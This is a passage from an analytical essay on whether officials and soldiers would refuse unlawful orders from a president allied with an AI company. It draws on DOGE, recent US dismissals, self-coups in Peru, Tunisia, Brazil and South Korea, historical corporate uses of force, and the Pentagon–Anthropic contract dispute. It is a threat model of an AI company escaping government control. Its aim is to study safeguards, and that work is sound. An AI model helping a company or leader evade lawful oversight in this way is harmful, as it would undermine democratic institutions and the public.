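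Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that after a judge barred DOGE from the Social Security Administration's records, many employees kept providing access because they feared dismissal. The government had said the access was for efficiency. Bloomberg's *Trump’s DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that DOGE members had been in contact with a political group that wanted help analysing state voter rolls. A White House spokesman called the lawsuits over DOGE a "witch-hunt" to protect the bureaucracy. The employees who gave DOGE access could not have known about the voter rolls, just as an officer obeying order 2 could not know what the company would do with the files.

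### When a threat to resign works

The two threats that worked share several features that the other two cases lack.

| Case | Did officials act together? | Could the president still change course? | Could he do without them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | No, one refused after another | Yes, but he pressed on | Yes, for a few days | Third official obeyed |
| 2004 | Yes | Yes, though he had already signed | Not easily, in an election year | Bush changed the program |
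| 2021 | Yes | Yes, he had not yet appointed Clark | No, he needed the department's credibility | Trump kept Rosen |
| 2025 | Only a few, on separate days | Musk's team was already inside | Yes, he was closing the agency | Team got in the same day |

Four famous cases cannot establish a rule, and a threat that worked quietly would have left no record. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a president can fill one vacancy, but twenty resignations on the same morning would cause a scandal and empty the department. Civilian officials can also lawfully agree to resign together, since doing so is not mutiny.

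Events since 2025 suggest that the last feature, the damage done by losing people, matters most. In February 2025 the Justice Department's new leaders told prosecutors to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting US attorney in Manhattan and several other prosecutors resigned before anyone had filed the request to dismiss the case. Their superiors then told a group of the remaining lawyers to find someone to sign it, and one did so to spare the others. The prospect of mass resignations had stopped Trump in 2021, but four years later his appointees accepted them.

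Resistance at the FBI achieved a little more. Early in 2025 the acting leaders withheld the names of employees who had worked on the 6 January cases, then handed the names over within days. The mass dismissal that agents feared did not follow, and the delay and the lawsuits may have helped prevent it. That August the administration dismissed Brian Driscoll, who had been the acting director.

Other officials lost their jobs without any known refusal to obey an order. Trump removed General Timothy Haugh, the head of the NSA, in April 2025 after the activist Laura Loomer accused him of disloyalty. Trump gave no public reason. In May the director of national intelligence dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies. The council had recently contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. The director's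 office accused the two of politicizing intelligence. Whatever the motive, other analysts could see that an unwelcome finding might lead to dismissal. A president might never need to give order 1 if analysts already expected a report on his favorite company to end their careers.

Some officials still resign on principle. In January 2026 Tracee Mergen, a supervisor in the FBI's Minneapolis office, quit when she was told to stop investigating the immigration agent who had killed Renee Good, according to Gotbaum and O'Keefe. Her departure drew attention to the instruction, but by leaving she also stopped investigating, which is what the president had asked for. An analyst who resigned over order 1 would help the company in the same way, and could not lawfully tell anyone why.

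## Self-coups in other countries

American officials have so far faced only the early stages of an attempt to hold power unlawfully, but officials in other countries have been ordered to carry one out, including by shutting a legislature. How they responded is the closest available evidence on order 5, in which troops keep Congress from meeting, although none of their leaders was acting for a company.

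### What the datasets count

The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. They include only cases in which the leader took or sponsored a concrete, illegal action against others in the system, such as judges or legislators, to gain power or stay in office longer. More than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. A third of the 46 took place in the past decade.

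Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, found a much lower success rate for presidents in democracies. Starting from a list of 943 coups, they identified 31 self-coups under all kinds of government. Presidents in democracies succeeded in only two of seven attempts, while dictators succeeded in 18 of 21. Both attempts in parliamentary democracies succeeded. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because if the true rate were 80%, the chance of two or fewer successes in seven would be about 0.5%. The studies probably differ because they count different events.

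Other researchers define self-coups differently. Baturo and Tolstrup, who include gradual takeovers, list 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, or nearly two per leader, so many leaders evidently expanded their power in more than one step. Arthur Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, found another 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria for his list of 147. He writes that scholars do not even agree on where and when self-coups have happened.

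The narrower definitions leave out most of the five test orders. Chin and Wright exclude Bolivian president Evo Morales's escape from term limits in 2017 because the courts approved it, and they would presumably exclude orders 1 and 2 for similar reasons. Orders 3 and 4 target protesters, state police and a rival firm rather than another branch of the national government. The success rates therefore apply mainly to order 5.

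Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that a self-coup succeeds or fails depending on whether the military backs the leader. In the democracies they compared, every leader who shut down another branch of government had the armed forces on his side, and almost every leader who failed did not. The exception was President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, who had military support but failed. In 2020, he entered the legislature with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him a few days later.

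It is hard to tell how much military support helps a self-coup succeed, because armies also respond to how the attempt is going. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the whole high court. The army withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace only after Congress had voted to depose him, so its withdrawal may have been as much a result of his failure as a cause of it.

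### Leaders choose their moment

A leader who expects the generals to refuse will usually not ask them, so the datasets omit self-coups that were deterred in this way. Capozza (2026) makes a similar argument about coups in general in *When Coups Win*. On this account, plotters act as soon as their chances justify the danger, so their success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are.

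The same reasoning applies to a sitting leader. Suppose that a successful self-coup is worth 10 to a president, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to govern lawfully is worth 8. An attempt makes sense only if its chance of success exceeds 80%. If Congress is about to remove the president, governing lawfully may be worth only 2, and any chance above 20% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a possible reason why self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups. A sitting president has a good position to lose, and Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup.

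This calculation may also explain why some presidents attempt self-coups and fail. Guatemala's Jorge Serrano was under investigation for corruption in 1993, and Indonesia's Abdurrahman Wahid already faced impeachment in 2001. Both had little to lose but lacked the army's support. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke, whose work Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, argues that presidents are most likely to attempt a self-coup when the stakes are high and they cannot build a majority in the legislature.

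A president allied with an AI company might have years left in office and a friendly Congress. He could wait, see who complied with orders 1 and 2, and replace those who had not. If he then gave order 5, he would probably have good reason to expect obedience. The high success rate is therefore a reasonable indication of the danger from leaders who choose their moment, but a poor guide to whether soldiers would obey an order given at a random time.

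### Officers watch one another

Naunihal Singh explains obedience during a coup as a coordination problem. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of coordination games: "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He studied all known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducted long interviews about seven in Ghana. Most of the officers he met there said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they joined, and that they wanted to be on the winning side and keep their soldiers alive.

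A small example shows how this can defeat people who agree with each other. Two colonels receive an order to surround parliament, and both think it illegal. Each commands enough troops to hold the cordon alone, so it fails only if both refuse. The payoffs follow a common model of coups, which *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) adapts for use with real data. In this model, people who act gain if enough others join them and lose if too few do. The table gives the first colonel's payoff, using invented numbers.

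| | Second colonel obeys | Second colonel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First colonel obeys | 0 | 0 |
| First colonel refuses | −10 | 5 |

If the first colonel expects her colleague to obey, she does better by obeying too. If she expects him to refuse, she should refuse. Either pattern can sustain itself, although both colonels would prefer to refuse together. When q is the chance that her colleague refuses, refusing pays for her only if:

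5q > 10(1 − q), which means q > 2/3

Suppose she puts q, the chance that her colleague refuses, at 50%. Refusing is then worth −2.5, so she obeys, and so does he if he reasons the same way. If parliament votes against the leader on live television, she might raise q to 80%, which makes refusing worth 2. She already thought the order illegal, but the vote makes her think her colleague is more likely to refuse. The vote might also make a court-martial less likely. If that cut her loss from refusing alone from 10 to 2.5, she would refuse once q passed one third.

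Officers do not know how many refusals would be enough to stop a self-coup. In the model used by Baker and colleagues, each person gets a slightly different impression of the regime's strength and acts against it only if it seems weak enough. Because of this uncertainty, the model predicts one outcome instead of two. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tests have given such predictions only limited support.

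If Singh is right, control of information matters a lot. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms tried to seize power. They had far more force than Russian president Boris Yeltsin's supporters. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit and their troops were deserting. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and they cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

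A president can go on television and announce that he has already won, without first having to capture a broadcasting station as other coup plotters try to do. He also outranks every general, and Singh found that coup attempts succeed more often the higher the rank of their leaders. He doesn't need most of the army either. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing because they were unsure of one another.

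Critics doubt that expectations explain as much as Singh claims. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, notes that senior officers may succeed because they command more force, not because others find them more credible. But Capozza's work describes success as highest among those with the least firepower. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 attempt in Ghana that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

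Orbach's objection applies most directly to order 5. In February 1936 young Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo and assassinated political and military leaders. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Support then collapsed because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. Beliefs about who has the right to command can therefore determine what everyone expects others to do. An American court ruling would have a similar effect only if officers trusted one another to treat it as final.

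### Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021

On 5 April 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. His party held few seats, and Congress had resisted decrees giving him extraordinary powers against terrorism. Soldiers surrounded the building with tanks and kept its members out. The military high command declared its support for him.

Fujimori had prepared for this. He and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had influenced military promotions, and a loyal general had taken command of the army a few months earlier. Polls also found that roughly four in five people approved of what he had done, at a time when the country was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Members of the closed Congress swore in his vice president as the lawful leader about two weeks after the coup, but this had no effect. In November, officers under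 General Jaime Salinas plotted to remove Fujimori and restore the constitution, and the government arrested them.

Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister on 25 July 2021. Soldiers at the gates stopped the speaker from entering. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal, 2024) describes how Saied had courted the army, which earlier governments had neglected. He appointed a military doctor as health minister, gave the army the lead in the response to covid, and promoted top officers to ranks they had rarely held.

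Saied also had an argument that sounded legal, because Tunisia's constitution gave the president emergency powers. But it required parliament to remain in session while he used them. It also gave a constitutional court a role in checking them, but politicians had never managed to set the court up, so no judges had clear authority to rule on his claim. Crowds celebrated in the streets. One army general later told Grewal, "To say 'no, this is unconstitutional' would have been intervention into the political arena."

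That answer is close to what Huntington would have wanted from an officer, and Grewal thinks this is the problem. He thinks powerful, politicized armies are more likely to stage coups of their own, while weaker, apolitical ones are more likely to help a president carry out a self-coup. A neglected army has more to gain from a president's favors, and officers who have learned to stay out of politics may see refusal as a political act. He sets out to test this in *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* with a new cross-national dataset.

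Peru fits the theory badly, because its army had ruled the country from 1968 to 1980 and still obeyed Fujimori. The theory is only partly worrying for the United States, because a president has little to offer armed forces that already receive enormous budgets. But American officers are as used to deferring to civilian leaders as any in the world. If Grewal is right, the professionalism that makes an American military coup so unlikely could make order 5 easier to carry out, at least until a court ruled.

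### Peru and Brazil in 2022

Thirty years after Fujimori's speech, another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried the same thing. On 7 December 2022, shortly before Congress was due to vote on removing him, he announced on television that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. He also ordered a curfew and a reorganization of the courts. The constitution allowed a president to dissolve Congress only after it had rejected two cabinets, which had not happened.

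The armed forces and the police said jointly that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Congress removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him as he headed to the Mexican embassy. All this took about two hours. Castillo had no loyal high command and little public support, and several of his ministers resigned after the speech. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison.

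The two Peruvian cases are useful to compare because the country and the order were much the same. Fujimori had spent months securing the generals' support, while Castillo seems to have spoken first and hoped they would follow. But the circumstances also differed. In 1992 many Peruvians feared the insurgency more than they valued Congress, and by 2022 they had seen the results of Fujimori's rule, including his imprisonment for human rights abuses.

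Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. That December, Bolsonaro met privately with the heads of the armed forces to discuss a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos Baptista Junior, testified that they had opposed the decree. Baptista Junior said that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had put his forces at the president's disposal, which Garnier denied.

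Bolsonaro never issued the decree. The army is by far the largest service, and the navy could hardly have controlled the country without it, so the split probably worked against him. In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison and Garnier to 24. Brazilian police also uncovered a plan by special forces officers to kill Lula, so not everyone below agreed with the refusal at the top.

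Grewal thinks that Brazilian generals had fewer qualms about refusing a president because they were used to politics. He also cites reports that pressure from the United States was decisive in convincing them. By contrast, the United States cut military aid to Tunisia slowly and only by half. Grewal wants donors to threaten all such armies with a prompt loss of aid. Goldsmith's preliminary finding that economic aid after a self-coup tends to make competitive elections less likely lends him some support. Foreign pressure would not help much in the AI scenario, because no foreign government has comparable influence over American generals.

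### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. He blamed "pro-North Korean anti-state forces", but the opposition's majority in the National Assembly was his practical problem. A military decree then banned political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the gates, and special forces soldiers arrived by helicopter. Some broke windows to get in, and parliamentary staff held them back with furniture and fire extinguishers.

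South Korean law requires a president to notify parliament of martial law, Michigan Public explains. Parliament cannot block the declaration in advance, but it can demand that martial law end. Many legislators hurried to the Assembly, and some climbed the fence. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Soldiers began to leave, and Yoon agreed to end it before dawn, about six hours after his speech.

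The soldiers had gone where their commanders sent them, and most of the resistance was to orders about what to do once they arrived. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. Kwak did not pass the order on. A colonel in the unit that defends the capital testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove legislators.

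Small delays also mattered. An officer who controlled flights over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him their purpose, until army headquarters overruled him. He only had to insist on the usual procedure, not judge whether martial law was constitutional. The vote came little more than an hour after the helicopters landed, so the delay may have been decisive.

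Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, received the order most like those given to intelligence officials in the AI scenario. He testified that Yoon told him by telephone to help the military's counterintelligence command round people up, and that its commander then asked him to help locate the politicians on a list. Hong took no action and lost his job within days. His refusal worked because the plotters needed his agency to find people, but an AI company that could track telephones itself would not have needed to ask him.

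Yoon also sent troops to the National Election Commission, on the theory that someone had rigged past elections. Soldiers entered one of its offices within minutes of the declaration and photographed the servers, apparently without resistance. The counterintelligence command had orders to remove servers, but its legal officers objected, and its men stayed outside. This is the closest foreign parallel to order 4, the seizure of a rival firm's computers. The soldiers obeyed when the task was quick and looked technical, and the lawyers influenced events only where a commander consulted them.

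Yoon had made only limited preparations. Three months earlier he had appointed an old ally, Kim Yong-hyun, as defense minister, and a few commanders knew something of the plan. Chin and Wright find it very unusual that he acted without the support of his own party's leaders. Several commanders sent troops to a working parliament before anyone balked. In DKI APCSS's *Coups and Civil-Military relations in South Korea* (2024), Lami Kim takes a less reassuring view of the armed forces, describing the episode as a reminder that civil-military relations can regress without vigilant management.

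The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection and gave Kim Yong-hyun 30 years. Prosecutors also charged senior officers who had sent troops, including Kwak, even though he had refused to carry out the worst part of the order.

### What separated obedience from refusal

| Case | Preparation of the armed forces | Public mood | Early ruling by parliament or a court | Response of the armed forces |
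|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 1992 | Loyal commanders in place | Strong support | None with any effect | Obeyed |
| Tunisia 2021 | Promotions and new roles | Crowds celebrated | No constitutional court existed | Obeyed |
| Peru 2022 | Very little | Unpopular president | Congress removed him in about two hours | Refused |
| Brazil 2022 | Long courtship, but no agreement among chiefs | Country almost evenly split | Electoral court had declared the winner | Army and air force refused |
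| South Korea 2024 | A few commanders | Unpopular president | Parliament voted in about two and a half hours | Deployed, then balked |

Preparation and popularity go together in these cases, so five examples are too few to tell which mattered more. Each also makes the other easier to achieve. Officers who saw celebrating crowds could expect their colleagues to obey, and Chin and Wright think that hostile crowds make soldiers nervous enough to defect. A president whose alliance with an AI company was popular would be in a position closer to Fujimori's than to Yoon's.

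Quick rulings probably helped, though some South Korean commanders had balked before parliament voted. The vote gave everyone else a reason to stop and helped each unit predict what the others were likely to do. Tunisia had nobody to issue an equally clear ruling, so each officer would have had to decide alone that the president was wrong. Grewal recommends channels through which soldiers and parliaments could refer a doubtful order to judges. That would work against order 5 if the judges answered within hours, but it would do little against an order nobody thought to refer.

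Memories of dictatorship do not by themselves explain why South Korea's self-coup failed while Peru's and Tunisia's succeeded. South Koreans remembered military rule and the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, but Peru's last military government had ended only 12 years before Fujimori's self-coup, and Tunisia's dictatorship had fallen only a decade before Saied's. Unlike the other two countries, South Korea had punished those responsible. In 1996 its courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, of mutiny and treason, so an officer in 2024 knew that even a successful seizure of power could end in prison.

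Fear of prosecution also makes refusal easier in the two-colonel example. Suppose the first colonel would lose 5 by obeying after her colleague had refused, because a later court could ask why she had not refused too. She should then refuse once q passes one half instead of two thirds. This holds only if she thinks a later government could prosecute her. Convictions in Brazil, Peru and South Korea may make that easier for officers elsewhere to believe.

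These cases are also easier than the AI scenario because four of the five leaders announced what they were doing on television. Officers, legislators and crowds learned at the same moment that they had to choose. Bolsonaro's decree would also have had to become public to take effect. Orders 1 and 2 would not present everyone with the choice at once. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) suggests that leaders may come to rely less on soldiers and more on liberal rhetoric and on co-opting or sidelining legislatures.

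In 2020, President Nayib Bukele took soldiers into El Salvador's legislature but had to back down. His party won a large majority there the next year, and on its first day the new legislature dismissed the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, which had ruled against him. The police only had to escort the replacements into the building.

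## When governments have put force behind a company

The leaders who attempted those self-coups wanted power for themselves. Other governments have used force in ways that served a particular company, and those cases suggest how much soldiers and intelligence officers cared about who would profit from an order. None of the companies was trying to rule the country whose forces helped it, so the cases are better evidence about orders 3 and 4, in which troops guard the AI company's data centres and seize a rival's computers, than about order 5.

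### The Pullman strike, 1894

In 1894, during a deep depression, workers who built railway sleeping cars for the Pullman Company in Chicago went on strike. The company had cut their wages but not the rents it charged them in its company town. The American Railway Union supported them by refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars, and by the end of June the boycott had stopped much of the country's rail traffic.

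Attorney General Richard Olney had spent much of his career as a railroad lawyer, and one railroad still paid him a retainer larger than his government salary. He picked another railroad lawyer, Edwin Walker, to represent the federal government in Chicago. On 2 July two federal judges issued an injunction forbidding the union's leaders to interfere with trains that carried mail or goods between states. The next day President Grover Cleveland ordered the army into the city.

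Governor John Peter Altgeld of Illinois had not asked for troops and protested that the state could keep order with its own militia. Cleveland answered that strikers were obstructing the mail and that federal officers could not enforce the court's orders. He relied on Civil War-era laws that are now part of the Insurrection Act. In 1895 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the injunction. The governor would therefore have backed soldiers who suspected they were working for the railroads, but the president and the courts would have opposed them.

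No regular army unit is known to have refused. John Schofield, the army's commanding general, recalled that General Nelson Miles, who commanded the troops in Chicago, had advised against using them there. Miles led them anyway once President Cleveland decided to use them. Federal marshals also swore in about 3,600 deputies whom the railroads had chosen, armed and paid, as a federal commission later found. A president who doubted that soldiers would guard an AI company's data centres might try the same, since the US Marshals can still deputize outsiders.

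The clearest refusal came in California on 4 July, when militiamen the state had sent to clear the Sacramento railway depot would not advance on the strikers, many of whom were their neighbors. Regular soldiers from elsewhere reopened the line a week later. In order 3, a National Guard unit from the same state as the protesters might likewise be less willing to obey than regular troops from another part of the country.

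Historians generally accept that Olney wanted to break the strike and that the mail gave him a legal reason to act. Cleveland seems to have cared more about public order. Rioters burned hundreds of railway cars, although the worst violence came after the troops arrived. In *The Army and Civil Disorder* (1980), the historian Jerry Cooper argued that officers shared the outlook of property owners and so tended to see strikers as a threat. This fits Janowitz's theory that soldiers act on the values they share with civilians, in this case wealthier ones. Such officers would not need a bribe, or even a strict order, to help the railroads.

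### Ludlow, 1914

In September 1913 more than 10,000 coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike. Their largest employer was the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefeller family controlled. The company evicted strikers from its houses, and the union put them up in tents. After fighting between strikers and company guards, Governor Elias Ammons sent in the Colorado National Guard at the end of October. Many strikers welcomed the soldiers, expecting them to be neutral.

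The Guard did not stay neutral. Its commander, John Chase, detained strikers without charge, much as order 4 would have troops detain the rival firm's staff. The state struggled to pay for a long deployment, and many of the original soldiers went home. Officers replaced them with the company's mine guards, some of whom stayed on its payroll. By April 1914 most of the troops near the strikers' tent colony at Ludlow were company men. On 20 April they fought the strikers there for most of the day, and the colony burned. About 20 people on the strikers' side died, most of them children who had sheltered in a pit under a tent.

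In Denver, 82 members of a Guard company bound for the coalfield then refused to go, saying they would not shoot women and children. About 350 others went. Armed miners attacked mines and company guards for ten days, until President Woodrow Wilson sent federal troops, who disarmed both sides. Courts-martial acquitted the Guard's men of murder. They found that one lieutenant, Karl Linderfelt, had hit a captured strike leader with a rifle, but did not consider it a crime.

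Few historians doubt that the Guard at Ludlow had become a tool of the coal companies. Historians mostly argue about who fired first and what John D. Rockefeller Jr. knew. Nobody persuaded ordinary soldiers to fight for a company. They left, and company employees took their places in the Guard. Ludlow shows that a leader can replace people who refuse more quickly by recruiting those who already work for the company than by trying one candidate after another.

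### Guatemala, 1954

Guatemalans elected Jacobo Árbenz, a former army officer, as president in 1950. Two years later his government began redistributing uncultivated land from large estates, including about 400,000 acres owned by United Fruit, an American banana company and the country's largest landowner. The government set compensation according to the company's own tax valuations, at a small fraction of the nearly $16 million that the US State Department demanded.

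Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who directed the CIA, had both worked for a law firm that had represented United Fruit. In August 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a secret CIA operation to overthrow Árbenz, without making a public legal case for it. The agency armed a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, ran a radio station that exaggerated their strength, and tried to recruit Guatemalan officers.

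One American official did object on legal grounds. In June 1954, after the exiles had invaded and lost some of their aircraft, Allen Dulles asked Eisenhower for replacements. Henry Holland, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, brought law books to the meeting and argued against it. Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that he asked Dulles for the odds of success, and Dulles put them at about zero without the planes and 20% with them. Eisenhower sent the planes, and Holland stayed in his post.

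The Guatemalan army outnumbered the invaders by roughly ten to one, but its officers hardly fought. Many feared that defeating the exiles would bring in the US Marines. Officers at the front told Árbenz to step down, and he resigned on 27 June. These officers disobeyed an elected president, which helped the company. An American general would have no stronger foreign army to fear. But if the AI company's systems already ran much of the Pentagon's software, a general might think resisting the company was hopeless, as the Guatemalan officers thought about resisting Washington.

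In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer stressed United Fruit's influence. Piero Gleijeses, who worked through Guatemalan and American records for *Shattered Hope* (1991), thought the Eisenhower administration worried more about Árbenz's closeness to Guatemala's communists than about the company. He quotes one of their leaders, José Manuel Fortuny, as saying that the Americans would have overthrown them "even if we had grown no bananas". The Justice Department's antitrust suit against United Fruit, filed within days of Árbenz's fall, supports Gleijeses's view. But the company had spent years telling journalists and members of Congress that the land reform was communist, and officials who sincerely feared communism may have learned some of that fear from the company.

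An AI company could do something similar with China. If its staff briefed the White House and the intelligence agencies on how close the race was, officials who cared only about national security could end up serving the company's interests.

### Chile, 1970

In September 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist, narrowly won the most votes in Chile's presidential election. Nobody had a majority, so Congress had to choose the president on 24 October, and it customarily chose the leading candidate. The American conglomerate ITT owned most of Chile's telephone company and expected Allende to nationalize the company.

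ITT had good access to the CIA through John McCone, a former director of the agency who sat on the company's board. Before the vote, according to a Senate investigation in 1975, the CIA turned down ITT's money but advised it on how to send funds to Allende's conservative opponent. After the vote, McCone relayed ITT's offer of $1 million for any plan to keep Allende out of office. The government did not accept it.

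On 15 September President Richard Nixon still told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to prevent Allende from taking office. Helms's notes include "$10,000,000 available, more if necessary" and "make the economy scream". Nixon kept the order from the State Department, the Defense Department and the American ambassador in Chile. He had the authority of his office, and secrecy rules covered all such operations, so the few people who knew about the order could not ask anyone else whether it was lawful.

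The CIA's station chief in Santiago thought a coup was unlikely to succeed and repeatedly told headquarters so. His superiors called him to Washington and made clear they did not want to hear it again. He went back and kept working on the coup. Order 1, which tells an intelligence agency to stop reporting on the AI company, would probably meet the same kind of resistance, an objection in a classified cable that outsiders might not read for years.

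Chile's army commander, General René Schneider, was the main obstacle to a coup. He had said in public that the army would accept whatever Congress decided. Plotters tried to kidnap him on 22 October and shot him when he resisted, and he died three days later. The CIA had been in contact with that group and had given weapons to another. The shooting united most officers behind the constitution instead of setting off a coup, and Congress confirmed Allende two days after the attack.

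Schneider's successor, Carlos Prats, took the same view, but he resigned in August 1973 after losing his fellow generals' support. Augusto Pinochet replaced him and led a coup within three weeks. Chile's constitutional order had depended heavily on who commanded the army, which fits the replacement model.

Most historians think fear of a second Cuba influenced Nixon far more than ITT's telephone business did. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, worried about Soviet influence and the example an elected Marxist would set elsewhere. Business connections did help people get access to the White House, though. Nixon gave his order the day Agustín Edwards, a Chilean newspaper owner, met Kissinger in Washington. The head of Pepsi, a friend of Nixon's, helped arrange the meeting.

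### What soldiers objected to

| Case | Official reason | Who balked, and why | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullman 1894 | Mail and court orders | Sacramento militia, facing neighbors | Regulars did the job a week later |
| Ludlow 1914 | Public order | 82 Guard soldiers, after children died | Others went |
| Guatemala 1954 | Communism | Guatemalan officers, fearing invasion | Elected president fell |
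| Chile 1970 | Communism | General Schneider, for the constitution | Allende took office |

Nobody in these cases is known to have refused because a company would benefit. Soldiers objected to shooting neighbors and children, and one general objected to overriding Congress. In the two American cases the company's interest was obvious, since every soldier at a Pullman blockade knew whose trains he was moving. Protecting a business from a mob is ordinary police work that always benefits the owner, and the same would be true of guarding a data centre.

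Soldiers sometimes understood what they had taken part in only much later. Smedley Butler, a highly decorated Marine general, obeyed orders through more than 30 years of campaigns, including several in Latin America. In 1935, after he had retired, he wrote that he had been "a gangster for capitalism".

These four cases are famous partly because governments did use force, so they are little help in estimating how often officials talked a leader out of it. The company's goal would also be different in the AI scenario. The railroads wanted their trains to run and United Fruit wanted its land, and a later government could have reversed either result. An officer who learned that a company was trying to escape the control of any later government would have a much stronger reason to refuse than any soldier had in 1894, but the official reason for the order would be designed to keep officers from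 learning this.

### Technology executives in uniform

The US government now depends on AI companies more closely than Eisenhower's government depended on United Fruit, and some of the ties are personal. On 13 June 2025 the army swore in four technology executives as part-time reserve officers in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research leader who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as senior advisers who help bring in new technology quickly.

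All four started as lieutenant colonels, a rank that the military news site Task & Purpose called unusually high for new officers. Career officers typically need more than 15 years to reach it. In June 2026 the army added three more executives, after shortening the program that commissions skilled civilians directly as officers, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The comparison with Ludlow is only partly fair. The mine guards of 1914 carried rifles and fought the company's own workers, while these executives give advice, command no troops, and swear the officer's oath to the Constitution. The army needs their knowledge because few career officers have built an AI system.

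The unit matters more for order 2, which gives company staff access to classified systems. A security officer might question that order if it concerned an outsider, as the officers at USAID did when Musk's team arrived, but would probably ask fewer questions about a lieutenant colonel. The executives' rank would not entitle them to see everything, but it would make the request look routine.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

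Selling to the government can also go badly for a company. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". The dispute that followed went quickly, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the appeals court's opinion:

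- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk".
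- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as was practical, and within 180 days at most.

The theory of civilian control gives Hegseth's position some support, because software companies are not elected. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, it holds a veto that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs lacks. A company that wanted power could write restrictions that served its own interests.

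However, "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit, and it would probably allow orders 1 and 2 and the start of order 3. A secret legal opinion, like the one on the boat strikes, could stretch that limit further. Anthropic's contract terms worked rather like an official's advance objection to a category of order. The government then treated the company as it can treat such an official, and looked for a replacement.

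The courts split over whether the measures went too far. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic, calling the measures "illegal and baseless" and finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The newsletter Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but it may not brand Anthropic a security risk for refusing its terms, order other agencies to cut ties, or bar military contractors from unrelated business with the company.

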